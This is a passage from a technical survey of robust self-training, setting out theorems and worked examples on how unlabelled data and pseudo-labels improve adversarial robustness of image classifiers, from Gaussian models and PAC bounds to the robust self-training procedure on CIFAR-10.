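The proof conditions on the $n$ labelled examples the learner has seen. Given these examples, $\mu$ has a normal distribution around a best guess $\bar z$. New inputs from the positive and negative classes are then normally distributed around $\bar z$ and $-\bar z$ respectively, with the same covariance. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

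Few examples lead to a cautious guess, with coordinates much smaller than those of $\mu$. Each coordinate of $\bar z$ is $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$ times a standard normal variable, so the expected adversarial risk is at least

$$\frac12 \Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right], \qquad v \sim N(0, I).$$

The logarithm in the simpler statement comes from $\|v\|_\infty$, the largest of $d$ normal variables, which grows slowly with $d$. The attacker in this proof uses only one perturbation per class and chooses it without using the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same perturbation therefore works against every learner and on many inputs at once, as adversarial examples for real networks often do.

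At the sizes in the example, however, the lower bound is too weak to be useful. Its simple form applies only up to 0.68 labels, which is less than one label. The sharper form gives a risk of at least 31% for three labels, 0.03% for four, and practically zero for ten. The 84% figure therefore describes only the averaging rule, and the theorem does not determine how well another learner could do with ten labels.

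The theorem gives a meaningful bound for ten labels only when $d$ is much larger. With $n_0$ and $\epsilon$ unchanged, the sharper form gives a minimum risk of 0.01% at $d$ = 1 million, 39% at 2 million and 49% at 3 million. The simple form rules out ten labels only when $d$ is at least about 52 million. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, although the model's $d$ is not a pixel count.

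### Self-training and the cost of wrong labels

Carmon and colleagues apply the averaging rule twice. The average of the $n$ labelled inputs is the teacher. It gives each of $\tilde n$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_i$ a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$, and the student is the average of the pseudo-labelled inputs alone:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \frac{\tilde y_1 \tilde x_1 + \dots + \tilde y_{\tilde n} \tilde x_{\tilde n}}{\tilde n}.$$

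Replace $\tilde x_i$ with $y_i\mu + z_i$, where $y_i$ is the true label that nobody has seen. Each term becomes $\tilde y_i y_i \mu + \tilde y_i z_i$. The product $\tilde y_i y_i$ is $+1$ if the pseudo-label is right and $-1$ if it is wrong, so

$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \gamma\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i z_i, \qquad \gamma = 1 - 2 \times (\text{share of wrong pseudo-labels}).$$

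With many unlabelled inputs, the share of wrong pseudo-labels is close to the teacher's natural risk. Each wrong pseudo-label adds a copy of $-\mu$, which cancels a correct copy of $\mu$, so wrong pseudo-labels shorten the signal without changing its direction. A linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, so a shorter signal matters only relative to the noise.

The noise has a variance of about $\sigma^2/\tilde n$ per coordinate, however many pseudo-labels are wrong. Dividing the whole estimator by $\gamma$ leaves $\mu$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2/(\gamma^2\tilde n)$, which is what $\gamma^2\tilde n$ correctly labelled inputs would give. The student's ratio is

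$$S \approx \left(\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{d}} + \frac{n_0}{\gamma^2\tilde n}\right)^{-1/2},$$

and reaching a given risk takes $1/\gamma^2$ times as many inputs as it would with true labels. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of inputs, the factor is 1.6. At 30% it is about 6, and at 45% it is 100. At 50% the signal disappears, and a teacher that is wrong more often than right produces a student with its answers reversed.

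The teacher's mistakes depend on the noise, which complicates the argument. The teacher computes $\tilde y_i$ from $\tilde x_i$, and it errs when the noise along its weight vector pushes the input to the wrong side of the decision boundary. Carmon and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that the first one lies along the teacher's weights. The pseudo-label then depends only on that coordinate, so the noise in the other $d - 1$ directions still averages out.

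The average noise in the teacher's direction does not vanish, however many unlabelled inputs there are, but its length is at most about 0.8σ. In the example its length is 15, compared with 215 for the shrunken signal $\gamma\mu$. This noise points towards the teacher, which is slightly aligned with $\mu$. Its effect on the student's risk is negligible, and its size relative to the signal falls as $d/n_0$ grows.

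The ten-label teacher in the example is wrong 16% of the time, so $\gamma$ is 0.68 and $1/\gamma^2$ is 2.2. A thousand unlabelled inputs are then worth about 460 labelled ones. The closed formulas give:

| Training data | Natural risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled | 16% | 84% |
| 100 labelled | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10 labelled, 100 unlabelled | 2% | 45% |
| 10 labelled, 1,000 unlabelled | below 0.001% | 0.02% |
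| 1,000 labelled | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

To reach an adversarial risk of 0.1%, the student needs about 760 unlabelled inputs in addition to the ten labels, while the averaging rule needed 350 labels. More labels make the teacher more accurate, so the student needs fewer unlabelled inputs. With twenty labels, the teacher's error is 8% and the student needs about 500.

Carmon and colleagues' general theorem again requires $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ to exceed a constant. Given at least $n_0$ labels, the student's expected adversarial risk is at most 0.1% if

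$$\tilde n \ge n_0 \cdot 288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

This is 72 times the number of labelled inputs in their proposition. A factor of 36 arises because the proof guarantees only $\gamma \ge 1/6$, and the number of inputs needed scales with $1/\gamma^2$. The remaining factor of 2 comes from a loose bound on the noise. A typical teacher with $n_0$ labels has $\gamma$ near 0.68, so the true factor is closer to 2 than to 72.

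The theorem doesn't cover the example, because its proof needs $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ to be at least about 56 and here it is 6.25. With ten labels and $\epsilon = 0.25$, $d$ would have to be about 8 million. Applying the formula to the example anyway gives 18,000 unlabelled inputs, compared with 760 from the exact calculation.

In the theorem, the number of labels stays at $n_0$ as $d$ increases, and only the number of unlabelled inputs grows with $\sqrt d$. If all the examples are labelled, every learner needs a number of them that grows with $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. Carmon and colleagues conclude that robustness in this model requires more inputs but no more labels.

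### Robustness from a single label

Uesato and colleagues analysed the same two-step procedure with a single label. They assumed $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$ and proved that, with high probability, the student's adversarial risk is at most 1% if the number of unlabelled inputs is at least

$$m = 256\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

for $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and ¼. For smaller $\epsilon$, 100 inputs are enough. The growth with $\sqrt d$ is the same as in Carmon and colleagues' theorem.

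The teachers in the two theorems differ greatly in accuracy, though. Setting $n_0 = 1$ in Carmon and colleagues' model gives $\sigma = d^{1/4}$, which is at least 32 times the noise that Uesato and colleagues allow. A teacher trained on one label is then wrong about 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% at the lower noise. Uesato and colleagues' theorem is therefore a much weaker test of tolerance to wrong pseudo-labels, because few occur.

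The lower noise also means that unlabelled data become necessary only when the dimension $d$ is very large. By the closed formula, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, $\mu$ all ones and the largest noise the theorem allows, the one-label teacher is robust without them until $d$ reaches about 600 million. Like the lower bound, the theorem describes growth rates and is not a guide to how many inputs to collect.

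The result of Uesato and colleagues is more general in one respect, because it would hold for any teacher with more than 99% accuracy, including a non-linear one. Their proof sums the failure probabilities over all $2^m$ possible assignments of the pseudo-labels, so it doesn't matter how the teacher's pseudo-labels depend on the noise.

Instead of pseudo-labels, Zhai and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. This direction is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (v^\top x_i)^2$ over the unlabelled inputs. The inputs have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction at right angles to $\mu$, and the distance between the two clouds adds $d$ to the variance along $\mu$. The vector $v$ is therefore close to the line through the two centres.

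PCA cannot determine which end of the line belongs to which class, because exchanging the two labels leaves the distribution of unlabelled inputs unchanged. One labelled example settles this. If $(x^L, y^L)$ is that example, the classifier's weights are

$$\hat w = \text{sign}\left(y^L\, v^\top x^L\right) v.$$

One label is enough because only the sign of $v$ remains to be chosen. If $v$ lay exactly along $\mu$, the labelled example would give the wrong sign with probability $Q(\|\mu\|/\sigma)$, which is $Q(10)$ in the running example.

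Zhai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the classifier's adversarial risk is at most 1% when $\epsilon \le \tfrac12$, the noise $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$ and $d is sufficiently large$. Their theorem requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $d$, whereas self-training needs only $\sqrt d$. The larger requirement may come from the proof rather than from PCA. They cite a general result on estimating variances that assumes more inputs than coordinates, but the part of its error bound that depends on the number of inputs $n$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which becomes small once $n$ is well above $\sqrt d$.

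Carmon and colleagues also mention PCA and expectation–maximisation (EM) as alternatives to self-training. EM alternates between guessing labels and re-estimating the class centres. They describe their own procedure as similar to two steps of EM.

### Unlabelled inputs from neither class

A large unlabelled collection usually contains inputs that belong to none of the classes. To study this, Carmon and colleagues let a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs come from the two clouds and draw the rest from $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$, a cloud halfway between them. The teacher still gives every input a pseudo-label. An irrelevant input contributes noise to the average but no copy of $\mu$, so the student becomes

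$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \alpha\gamma\mu + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma$ is now computed on the relevant inputs only. The noise is about as large as before, so the total number of inputs has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. In the theorem, an adversarial risk of 0.1% is guaranteed with

$$\tilde n \ge n_0 \cdot \frac{288\,\epsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}.$$

If half of the inputs are irrelevant, the student in the running example needs about 3,000 inputs instead of 760. About 1,500 of these are relevant, roughly twice as many as before. In general, if a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs is relevant, the total needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$ and the number of relevant inputs as $1/\alpha$.

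Carmon and colleagues also prove a lower bound for self-training that matches this number of inputs up to a constant factor. When all coordinates of $\mu$ equal 1, there is a constant $c$ such that, if 288 is replaced by $c$, any smaller number of inputs leaves the expected adversarial risk at $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$ or more. Unlike the bound of Schmidt and colleagues, this one applies only to the two-step averaging procedure. Someone who could pick out the relevant inputs would have to collect only $1/\alpha$ times as many as if every input were relevant. This is a reason to filter a scraped collection before using it, as Carmon and colleagues did with their pictures from Tiny Images.

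The cloud of irrelevant inputs is a mild case, because it is no closer to one class than to the other. Carmon and colleagues note that the result would be similar for a cloud centred elsewhere, as long as its centre was nearly orthogonal to $\mu$. Irrelevant inputs that resembled one of the classes could do more harm.

### Where the model differs from images

In this model, an accurate enough linear classifier is automatically robust. The formula for adversarial risk subtracts at most $\epsilon\sqrt d/\sigma$ from $S$, so any rule that makes $S$ large lowers both risks. Both stages of the theorem's procedure use an ordinary learning rule, without an attacker. The same procedure does not make neural networks robust. A network that Carmon and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 pseudo-labelled pictures reached 96.4% natural accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. The model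 also lacks the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured by varying $\beta$, since the weights $\theta = \mu$ are nearly perfect on both.

The theorems thus support only part of the case for robust self-training. They show that pseudo-labels from a mediocre teacher can contain enough information to find a robust classifier, but not that adversarial training on them will find one when ordinary training does not.

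The teacher's mistakes do unusually little harm when the clouds are round, because the noise in the teacher's direction is independent of the noise in every other direction. Selecting on one direction therefore doesn't affect the others. If the clouds were elongated, the directions would be correlated, and the teacher's mistakes could turn the student's weights as well as shrink the signal. Photographs are more like the elongated case. A teacher that mistakes cats on grass for dogs will do so repeatedly, and more pictures of the same kind will not cancel the error. The $1/\gamma^2$ rule is therefore a prediction for mistakes without such a pattern, and experiments are needed to test how well it holds for real pseudo-labels.

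Carmon and colleagues remark that their guarantees hold for any proportion of the two classes, not just equal ones, and that only the lower bound changes, from ½ to the share of the smaller class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap for labelled data to a broader family of Gaussian models, in which the learner must also estimate an offset and the classifier works on transformed inputs.

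The restriction to linear classifiers matters more, as Schmidt and colleagues showed with a second model. Each coordinate of an input is $-1$ or $+1$ and matches the class pattern with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One label again gives a natural risk of at most 1%. The number of labels that linear classifiers need for robustness again grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, even when $\epsilon$ is only about as large as $\tau$. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so a single label is enough for robustness as well.

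Schmidt and colleagues tested this prediction by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. Two distributions that are equally easy for ordinary learning can therefore require very different amounts of data for robust learning. The right kind of classifier can sometimes remove the need for extra data, labelled or not.

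## Guarantees outside the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, a learner with enough labels for fair natural accuracy can become robust using only additional unlabelled inputs. Gaussian data might be a favourable case, however. The most general check is to assume nothing about the input distribution and ask how many labelled and unlabelled examples a learner needs in the worst case.

### Worst-case learning theory

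PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard framework for this question. Given a family $\mathcal{H}$ of two-class classifiers, the learner must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose risk is at most $\xi$, whatever distribution the examples come from. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) studies this problem with adversarial risk and a learner that has both labelled and unlabelled examples. The attacker may replace $x$ with any point in a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, such as the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$. In the realisable case, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero adversarial risk.

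In ordinary PAC learning, the number of labels grows with the VC dimension of the family, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Robust learning involves two further dimensions:

- $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}$ is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ inputs such that, for every choice of labels, some classifier in the family gives the chosen label $y_i$ to every point of $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$.
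- $\text{RS}_\mathcal{U}$, the robust shattering dimension, is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ pairs of inputs $(z_i^+, z_i^-)$ with overlapping perturbation sets and the following property. For every choice of labels, some classifier is positive on all of $\mathcal{U}(z_i^+)$ wherever $y_i$ is positive, and negative on all of $\mathcal{U}(z_i^-)$ wherever $y_i$ is negative.

The first is never larger than the second, and the second is never larger than the VC dimension. The gaps can be large. Linear classifiers on a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of $d+1$. Against an attacker who can move each input a Euclidean distance of 0.1, $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}$ is 100, however large $d$ is.

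In the realisable case, Attias and colleagues prove that the following numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples are enough:

$$m_l = O\left(\frac{\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}}{\xi}\log^2\frac{\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}}{\xi} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\xi}\right), \qquad m_u = \tilde O\left(\frac{\text{VC}\cdot\text{VC}^*}{\xi} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\xi}\right).$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. $\text{VC}^*$ is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged, and it can be exponentially larger than VC. The number of labels is close to optimal, because every method needs at least about $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}/\xi$ of them. The total number of examples must be at least about $\text{RS}_\mathcal{U}/\xi$, and without unlabelled inputs all these examples need labels. Unlabelled inputs therefore reduce the number of labels needed but not the total number of examples.

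A family of classifiers that Attias and colleagues take from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro illustrates the saving in labels. The family is defined on $n$ pairs of balls. The two balls in each pair touch at a single point, and different pairs do not touch. Every classifier in the family labels the first ball of each pair positive and the second negative, but may give the shared point either label. (The formula printed in the paper makes the shared point positive in every case, but the result requires its label to vary.) The learner knows the label of each centre before seeing any data, so $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}$ is zero. A robust classifier must give the shared point the same label as whichever centre occurs in the data, and in the realisable case at most one of the two can occur. One unlabelled input therefore determines the label of the shared point in its pair, and the learner needs about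 $n$ inputs for all the pairs. A fully supervised learner would need a label for each of these inputs, even though the labels would add no information.

#### The algorithm

The method of Attias and colleagues has the same two stages as robust self-training:

1. For each classifier in the family, mark with a star every input $x$ on which its answer is not constant over $\mathcal{U}(x)$. A star counts as a mistake. The VC dimension of the starred family is $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}$.
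2. Use the labelled examples and the starred family to learn a teacher with natural risk at most $\xi/3$.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with the teacher.
4. Train the student on these pseudo-labels with a robust supervised learner.

The teacher need not be robust. The proof uses the same inequality as the bound with a teacher's labels. A perfectly robust classifier has an adversarial error of at most $\xi/3$ against the teacher's labels. The robust learner comes within $\xi/3$ of this, so the student's adversarial error against these labels is at most $2\xi/3$. Replacing them with the true labels adds at most another $\xi/3$, for a total of at most $\xi$.

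The method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed without starring the inputs. If an ordinary learner replaces the first two steps, that number is roughly proportional to VC, compared with roughly $2^{\text{VC}}$ in earlier general guarantees.

The learners in steps 2 and 4 are very different from training one network by gradient descent. They combine many classifiers, and the result may lie outside $\mathcal{H}$. Attias and colleagues prove that learners sometimes need to be able to go outside $\mathcal{H}$. For some families $\mathcal{H}$, any learner restricted to $\mathcal{H}$ has an adversarial risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some distribution, even though $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect classifier for that distribution.

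#### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, the best classifier in the family has an adversarial risk $\eta$ above zero, and the guarantee weakens. The teacher's natural risk is at most $\eta + \xi/3$. Against the teacher's labels, the best classifier's adversarial error is at most $2\eta + \xi/3$, and the student's is at most $2\eta + 2\xi/3$. Against the true labels, the student's adversarial risk is therefore at most $3\eta + \xi$. The number of labels needed still depends on $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}$, but it grows as $1/\xi^2$ instead of $1/\xi$. With two classes, random guessing is wrong half the time, so the guarantee is useless once $\eta$ reaches about 17%.

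A learner that must reach an error of $\eta + \xi$ needs at least about $\text{RS}_\mathcal{U}/\xi^2$ labels, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. This is the same lower bound as for fully supervised learning, so unlabelled data no longer guarantees a saving in labels.

Attias and colleagues also state that a number of labels proportional to $\text{VC}_\mathcal{U}$ cannot in general guarantee a risk below $\tfrac32\eta$. Their proof uses pairs of touching balls on which the best classifier in the family is wrong half the time. A learner that has to guess between the family's two options is wrong three quarters of the time. But a learner that can use classifiers outside the family could give both balls the same label, chosen by a coin toss, and be wrong only half the time on average. The argument therefore seems to cover only learners that stay within the family. The paper leaves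 open what the lowest achievable risk is with so few labels.

A later theorem reduces the number of unlabelled inputs by relaxing the goal. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) keeps the labelling step but no longer requires the student to compete with the best classifier at exactly the same perturbation radius. The comparison is with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius, and $\gamma$ measures the difference. A simpler learner can then do the last step with

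$$m_u = \tilde O\left(\frac{\text{VC}\cdot d\,\left(\log(1 + 1/\gamma) + \log d\right) + \log(1/\delta)}{\xi^2}\right)$$

unlabelled inputs, where $d$ is the dimension of the input space. The factor $\text{VC}^*$ is gone, but the bound now depends on $d$ and grows faster as $\xi$ shrinks.

### Soft labels and the minimum supervision ratio

Najafi and colleagues do not assume that a robust classifier exists. Their guarantee depends on the fraction $\rho$ of the data that has labels, and their attacker may shift the whole distribution. Let $S$ be a completed dataset, which keeps the labelled examples and gives every unlabelled input a soft label. The training objective is

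$$\min_\theta\,\min_S\left\{\max_{P:\,W(P,S)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] + \frac{1-\rho}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\left[H\big(S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]\right\}, \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W(P,S)$ is the lowest average cost of moving probability to turn $S$ into $P$, and $r$ is the attacker's budget. The entropy $H$ is largest when a soft label gives every class the same probability. Since $\lambda$ is negative, the second term rewards uncertain labels.

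To make this computable, Najafi and colleagues replace the budget with a price $\kappa$ per unit of movement. In their experiments, movement costs the squared Euclidean distance and the attacker cannot change labels. The adversarial loss of an input with label $y$ is then

$$\varphi(x,y) = \max_{x'}\left[L(\theta,x',y) - \kappa\|x'-x\|^2\right].$$

A labelled input contributes $\varphi(x,y)$ to the objective. An unlabelled one contributes a soft minimum over the $K$ classes,

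$$\text{softmin}_\lambda = \frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac1K\sum_y e^{\lambda\varphi(x,y)}\right).$$

Suppose there are two classes, with adversarial losses of 0.2 and 3.0. At $\lambda=-1$ the soft minimum is 0.83, and training gives the lower-loss label a weight of 94%. This choice is optimistic because it relies on the model's own prediction. The computable form also allows positive $\lambda$. At $\lambda=+1$ the value is 2.37, and the higher-loss label gets the 94% weight. The value approaches the minimum loss as $\lambda\to-\infty$ and the maximum loss as $\lambda\to+\infty$.

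Optimism is risky because a bad classifier can have a low loss for some wrong label on every unlabelled input. It then looks good on the unlabelled data, and only the labelled data can expose it. The minimum supervision ratio is the fraction of labels needed to prevent this. Its definition starts from a set of classifiers for which the soft minimum does not understate the true adversarial loss on average. For the classifiers outside the set, let

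- $G$ be the smallest amount by which their true loss exceeds that of the best classifier, and
- $A$ be the largest advantage over the best classifier that one of them can gain from the soft minimum.

The advantage counts only on the unlabelled fraction $1-\rho$. Every classifier outside the set therefore loses to the best one by a margin $m$ if $G-(1-\rho)A\ge m$, or

$$\rho \ge 1 - \frac{G-m}{A}.$$

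The minimum supervision ratio is the lowest value of the right-hand side over all such sets, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if $G=0.2$ and $m=0.05$, 70% of the data must be labelled when $A=0.5$, but only about 6% when $A=0.16$.

For the guarantee, suppose that no loss exceeds $b$ and that each of the $n$ examples has a label with probability $\rho$, independently of the others. Let

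$$\Delta = 2b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} + 2\mathcal{R}_n,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_n$ is an adversarial version of Rademacher complexity. If $\rho$ is at least the minimum supervision ratio at margin $2\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true worst-case loss is at most the minimised objective plus $\Delta$. For families with a finite VC dimension, $\mathcal{R}_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ at a fixed $\rho$.

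This condition concerns the fraction of examples that are labelled, whereas the Gaussian theorems and Attias and colleagues' result require a certain number of labels. Adding unlabelled inputs to a fixed set of labels lowers $\rho$ and can break the condition, so the theorem does not establish the same kind of reduction in the labels needed. No one can check the condition on real images, because $G$ and $A$ depend on the unknown distribution. In their MNIST experiments, Najafi and colleagues labelled 1,000 of 60,000 images and usually set $\lambda=-1$, without knowing whether 1.7% was above the minimum. They suggest estimating the ratio from data as future work. Setting $\lambda=+\infty$ always satisfies the condition, but training then uses the label with the highest loss for every unlabelled input, which raises the objective and loosens the bound.

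### How a student can correct its teacher

In all of these arguments, the teacher's mistakes only add to the student's error. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give conditions under which the student removes some of them. Let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contain all points within a small distance of $x$ or of an augmented copy, such as a cropped version. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets $\mathcal{B}$ overlap, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of inputs in $V$. The distribution $P_i$ of class $i$ has $(a,c)$-expansion if

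$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a.$$

The first assumption is that every small part of a class has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as large. The second, separation, is that the true label stays constant over $\mathcal{B}(x)$ for all but a fraction $s$ of inputs.

The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its instability:

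$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\Pr\left[f(x)\ne t(x)\right] + \frac{2c}{c-1}\Pr\left[\exists\,x'\in\mathcal{B}(x): f(x')\ne f(x)\right].$$

The second probability is the smoothness term, with $\mathcal{B}(x)$ in place of the ball. Let $\bar a$ be the teacher's highest error rate on any class. Wei and colleagues require $\bar a$ to be below one third and sets of size up to $\bar a$ to expand by a factor greater than 3. With $c$ equal to the smaller of that factor and $1/\bar a$, they prove that

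$$R_{\text{nat}}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}R_{\text{nat}}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}s.$$

Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of every class, the expansion factor is 6 and separation is perfect. Suppose also that a completely stable student repeats the teacher's mistakes on 5% of all inputs. These inputs and their neighbours in the same classes make up at least 30% of the data. The teacher mislabels at most 10%, so at least 20% of the data are neighbours with correct pseudo-labels. A stable student must give neighbours the same label, because their sets overlap. Keeping the mistakes would therefore make it differ from the pseudo-labels on at least 20% of all inputs, compared with only 5% if it corrected them. The student fits the pseudo-labels better by correcting the mistakes, and the theorem limits its natural risk to 4%.

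The theorem is about natural risk, but the same objective also limits instability. In the example, the true classifier has an objective value of 14%, so the best student's instability is at most 5.8%. If $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains the attacker's ball, the smoothness bound limits the student's adversarial risk to 9.8%.

Expansion formalises the earlier concern about a teacher that mistakes cats on grass for dogs. The student can correct the error if those pictures have many correctly labelled cats as neighbours. If they form an isolated group, expansion fails and the student may keep the error.

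The assumption is about the whole distribution, not the training set, where pictures are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues tested it on pictures from BigGAN, an image generator. They searched the generator's possible outputs and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified pictures. The nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. The result makes expansion plausible for images, but it doesn't measure $c$ for photographs at a radius of 8/255.

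Wei and colleagues apply the result to a finite sample using a bound for neural networks. If a network can separate the classes with a large margin, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. Earlier methods based on similar assumptions needed a number that grew exponentially with the dimension.

### The cost in natural accuracy

Adversarial training usually raises natural risk. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating intervals, no amount of data could prevent this. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that imperceptible changes to photographs differ from this example because people classify the altered pictures correctly. They also found that the gap in natural error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set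 grew, which suggests that part of the increase comes from having too little data.

They study this in noiseless linear regression, where the target is a number, $y = x^\top\theta^*$. There are more weights than training points, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the learner picks the shortest one. Its natural error is the average squared error on new inputs, $(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ measures how strongly the inputs vary in each direction.

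#### A small example

Their example has three weights and one training input, $(0,0,1)$. Let the true weights be $\theta^*=(1,0,\theta_3)$, and let $\Sigma$ be diagonal with entries 1, 10 and any third value. The minimum-norm fit is $(0,0,\theta_3)$, which differs from $\theta^*$ only in the first weight, so its natural error is 1.

If we add a second input, $(1,1,0)$, with its correct target, 1, the first two weights must add up to 1. The shortest solution splits the total evenly, giving $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\theta_3)$. The first weight improves, but the second, which was exactly right, is now off by a half. Because inputs vary much more in the second direction, adding this correct example raises the natural error to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{10}{4} = 2.75$.

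For true weights with $\theta_1^*+\theta_2^*>0$ and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the first two directions, Raghunathan and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^* - 3\theta_2^*) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1^* - \theta_2^*).$$

Extra points can raise the natural error because the learner minimises the length of $\theta$, while the error depends on $\Sigma$. They never raise it if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, or if the training and extra points together span the whole space. A single extra point is also safe if it is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

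The same effect occurs with curves. Raghunathan and colleagues fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, to a few points from a staircase. Ordinary fitting gives a nearly straight line that follows the staircase well. Adding perturbed copies of the points forces the curve to be flat near each one. The fitting method also keeps bending to a minimum, so the curve continues in the wrong direction and misses the distant steps.

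#### What robust self-training changes

Unlabelled inputs reveal $\Sigma$. Robust self-training uses them to keep the student's predictions close to the teacher's on typical inputs, while the student must still fit the labelled data and keep its predictions constant under perturbations. In the three-weight example, this means choosing, among all weights that fit both points, those whose predictions are closest on average to the teacher's. The first two weights become $\tfrac{10}{11}$ and $\tfrac1{11}$, and the natural error drops to 0.09, below both the original 1 and the 2.75.

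This improvement is no accident. The constraints are linear and the true weights satisfy all of them. If one measures distance by $\Sigma$, the student is therefore the perpendicular projection of the teacher onto a flat set that contains the truth. By Pythagoras, the student cannot be further from the truth than the teacher. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

$$L_{\text{std}}(\text{student}) \le L_{\text{std}}(\text{teacher}), \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\text{student}) = L_{\text{std}}(\text{student}),$$

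where $L_{\text{std}}$ is the natural error and $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the error under the worst perturbation. The teacher can be any weight vector that fits the labelled data.

The group's earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that robust self-training removes most of the extra natural error on the staircase. Training points along the whole staircase would also solve the problem, and they don't need true labels because the straight line already predicts their heights well.

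The theorem requires noiseless linear targets and enough unlabelled inputs to determine $\Sigma$ exactly. It also covers only perturbations that leave the true target unchanged. If an allowed perturbation changes the true target, as in the alternating intervals, the true weights violate the constraints and the projection argument fails.

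## How training on pseudo-labels works

For neural networks, each of the two stages of self-training uses gradient descent to minimize its own loss. Published methods differ mainly in the student's loss and in whether the student's targets stay fixed during training.

### Robust self-training step by step

Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training (RST). Its inputs are a labelled set, an unlabelled set and a weight $w$ for the unlabelled pictures:

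```
Teacher
  1. Find weights that minimise
         the sum of L_standard(x, y) over the labelled pictures.
Pseudo-labels
  2. For each unlabelled picture u, store the teacher's label t(u).
Student
  3. Starting again with a new network, find weights that minimise
         the sum of L_robust(x, y) over the labelled pictures
         + w * the sum of L_robust(u, t(u)) over the unlabelled pictures.
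```

$L_{\text{standard}}$ is the cross-entropy on the unaltered picture. Carmon and colleagues use the TRADES loss with $\beta = 6$ for $L_{\text{robust}}$. The teacher assigns each picture its pseudo-label only once, before the student's training begins.

Most of the computation goes into step 3, because each update of the student needs a new attack. On CIFAR-10, each update uses a batch of 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled pictures. PGD takes ten steps of size 0.007, within a ball of radius 8/255, to search for the perturbation of each picture that most changes the student's probabilities. The update then changes the student's weights to reduce the loss on the whole batch. Carmon and colleagues made 39,000 updates, which took 28 hours on four GPUs. The student went through the labelled pictures about 100 times and the 500,000 unlabelled ones about ten times.

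If half of every batch is labelled pictures, $w$ is 0.1, because there are ten times as many unlabelled pictures as labelled ones. Each labelled picture therefore counts ten times as much as a pseudo-labelled one. Carmon and colleagues favour the labelled pictures because their labels are usually more accurate and because scraped pictures may be less relevant to the task. On SVHN, where the unlabelled pictures all show digits, they drew every batch from a single pool of both kinds, so $w = 1$.

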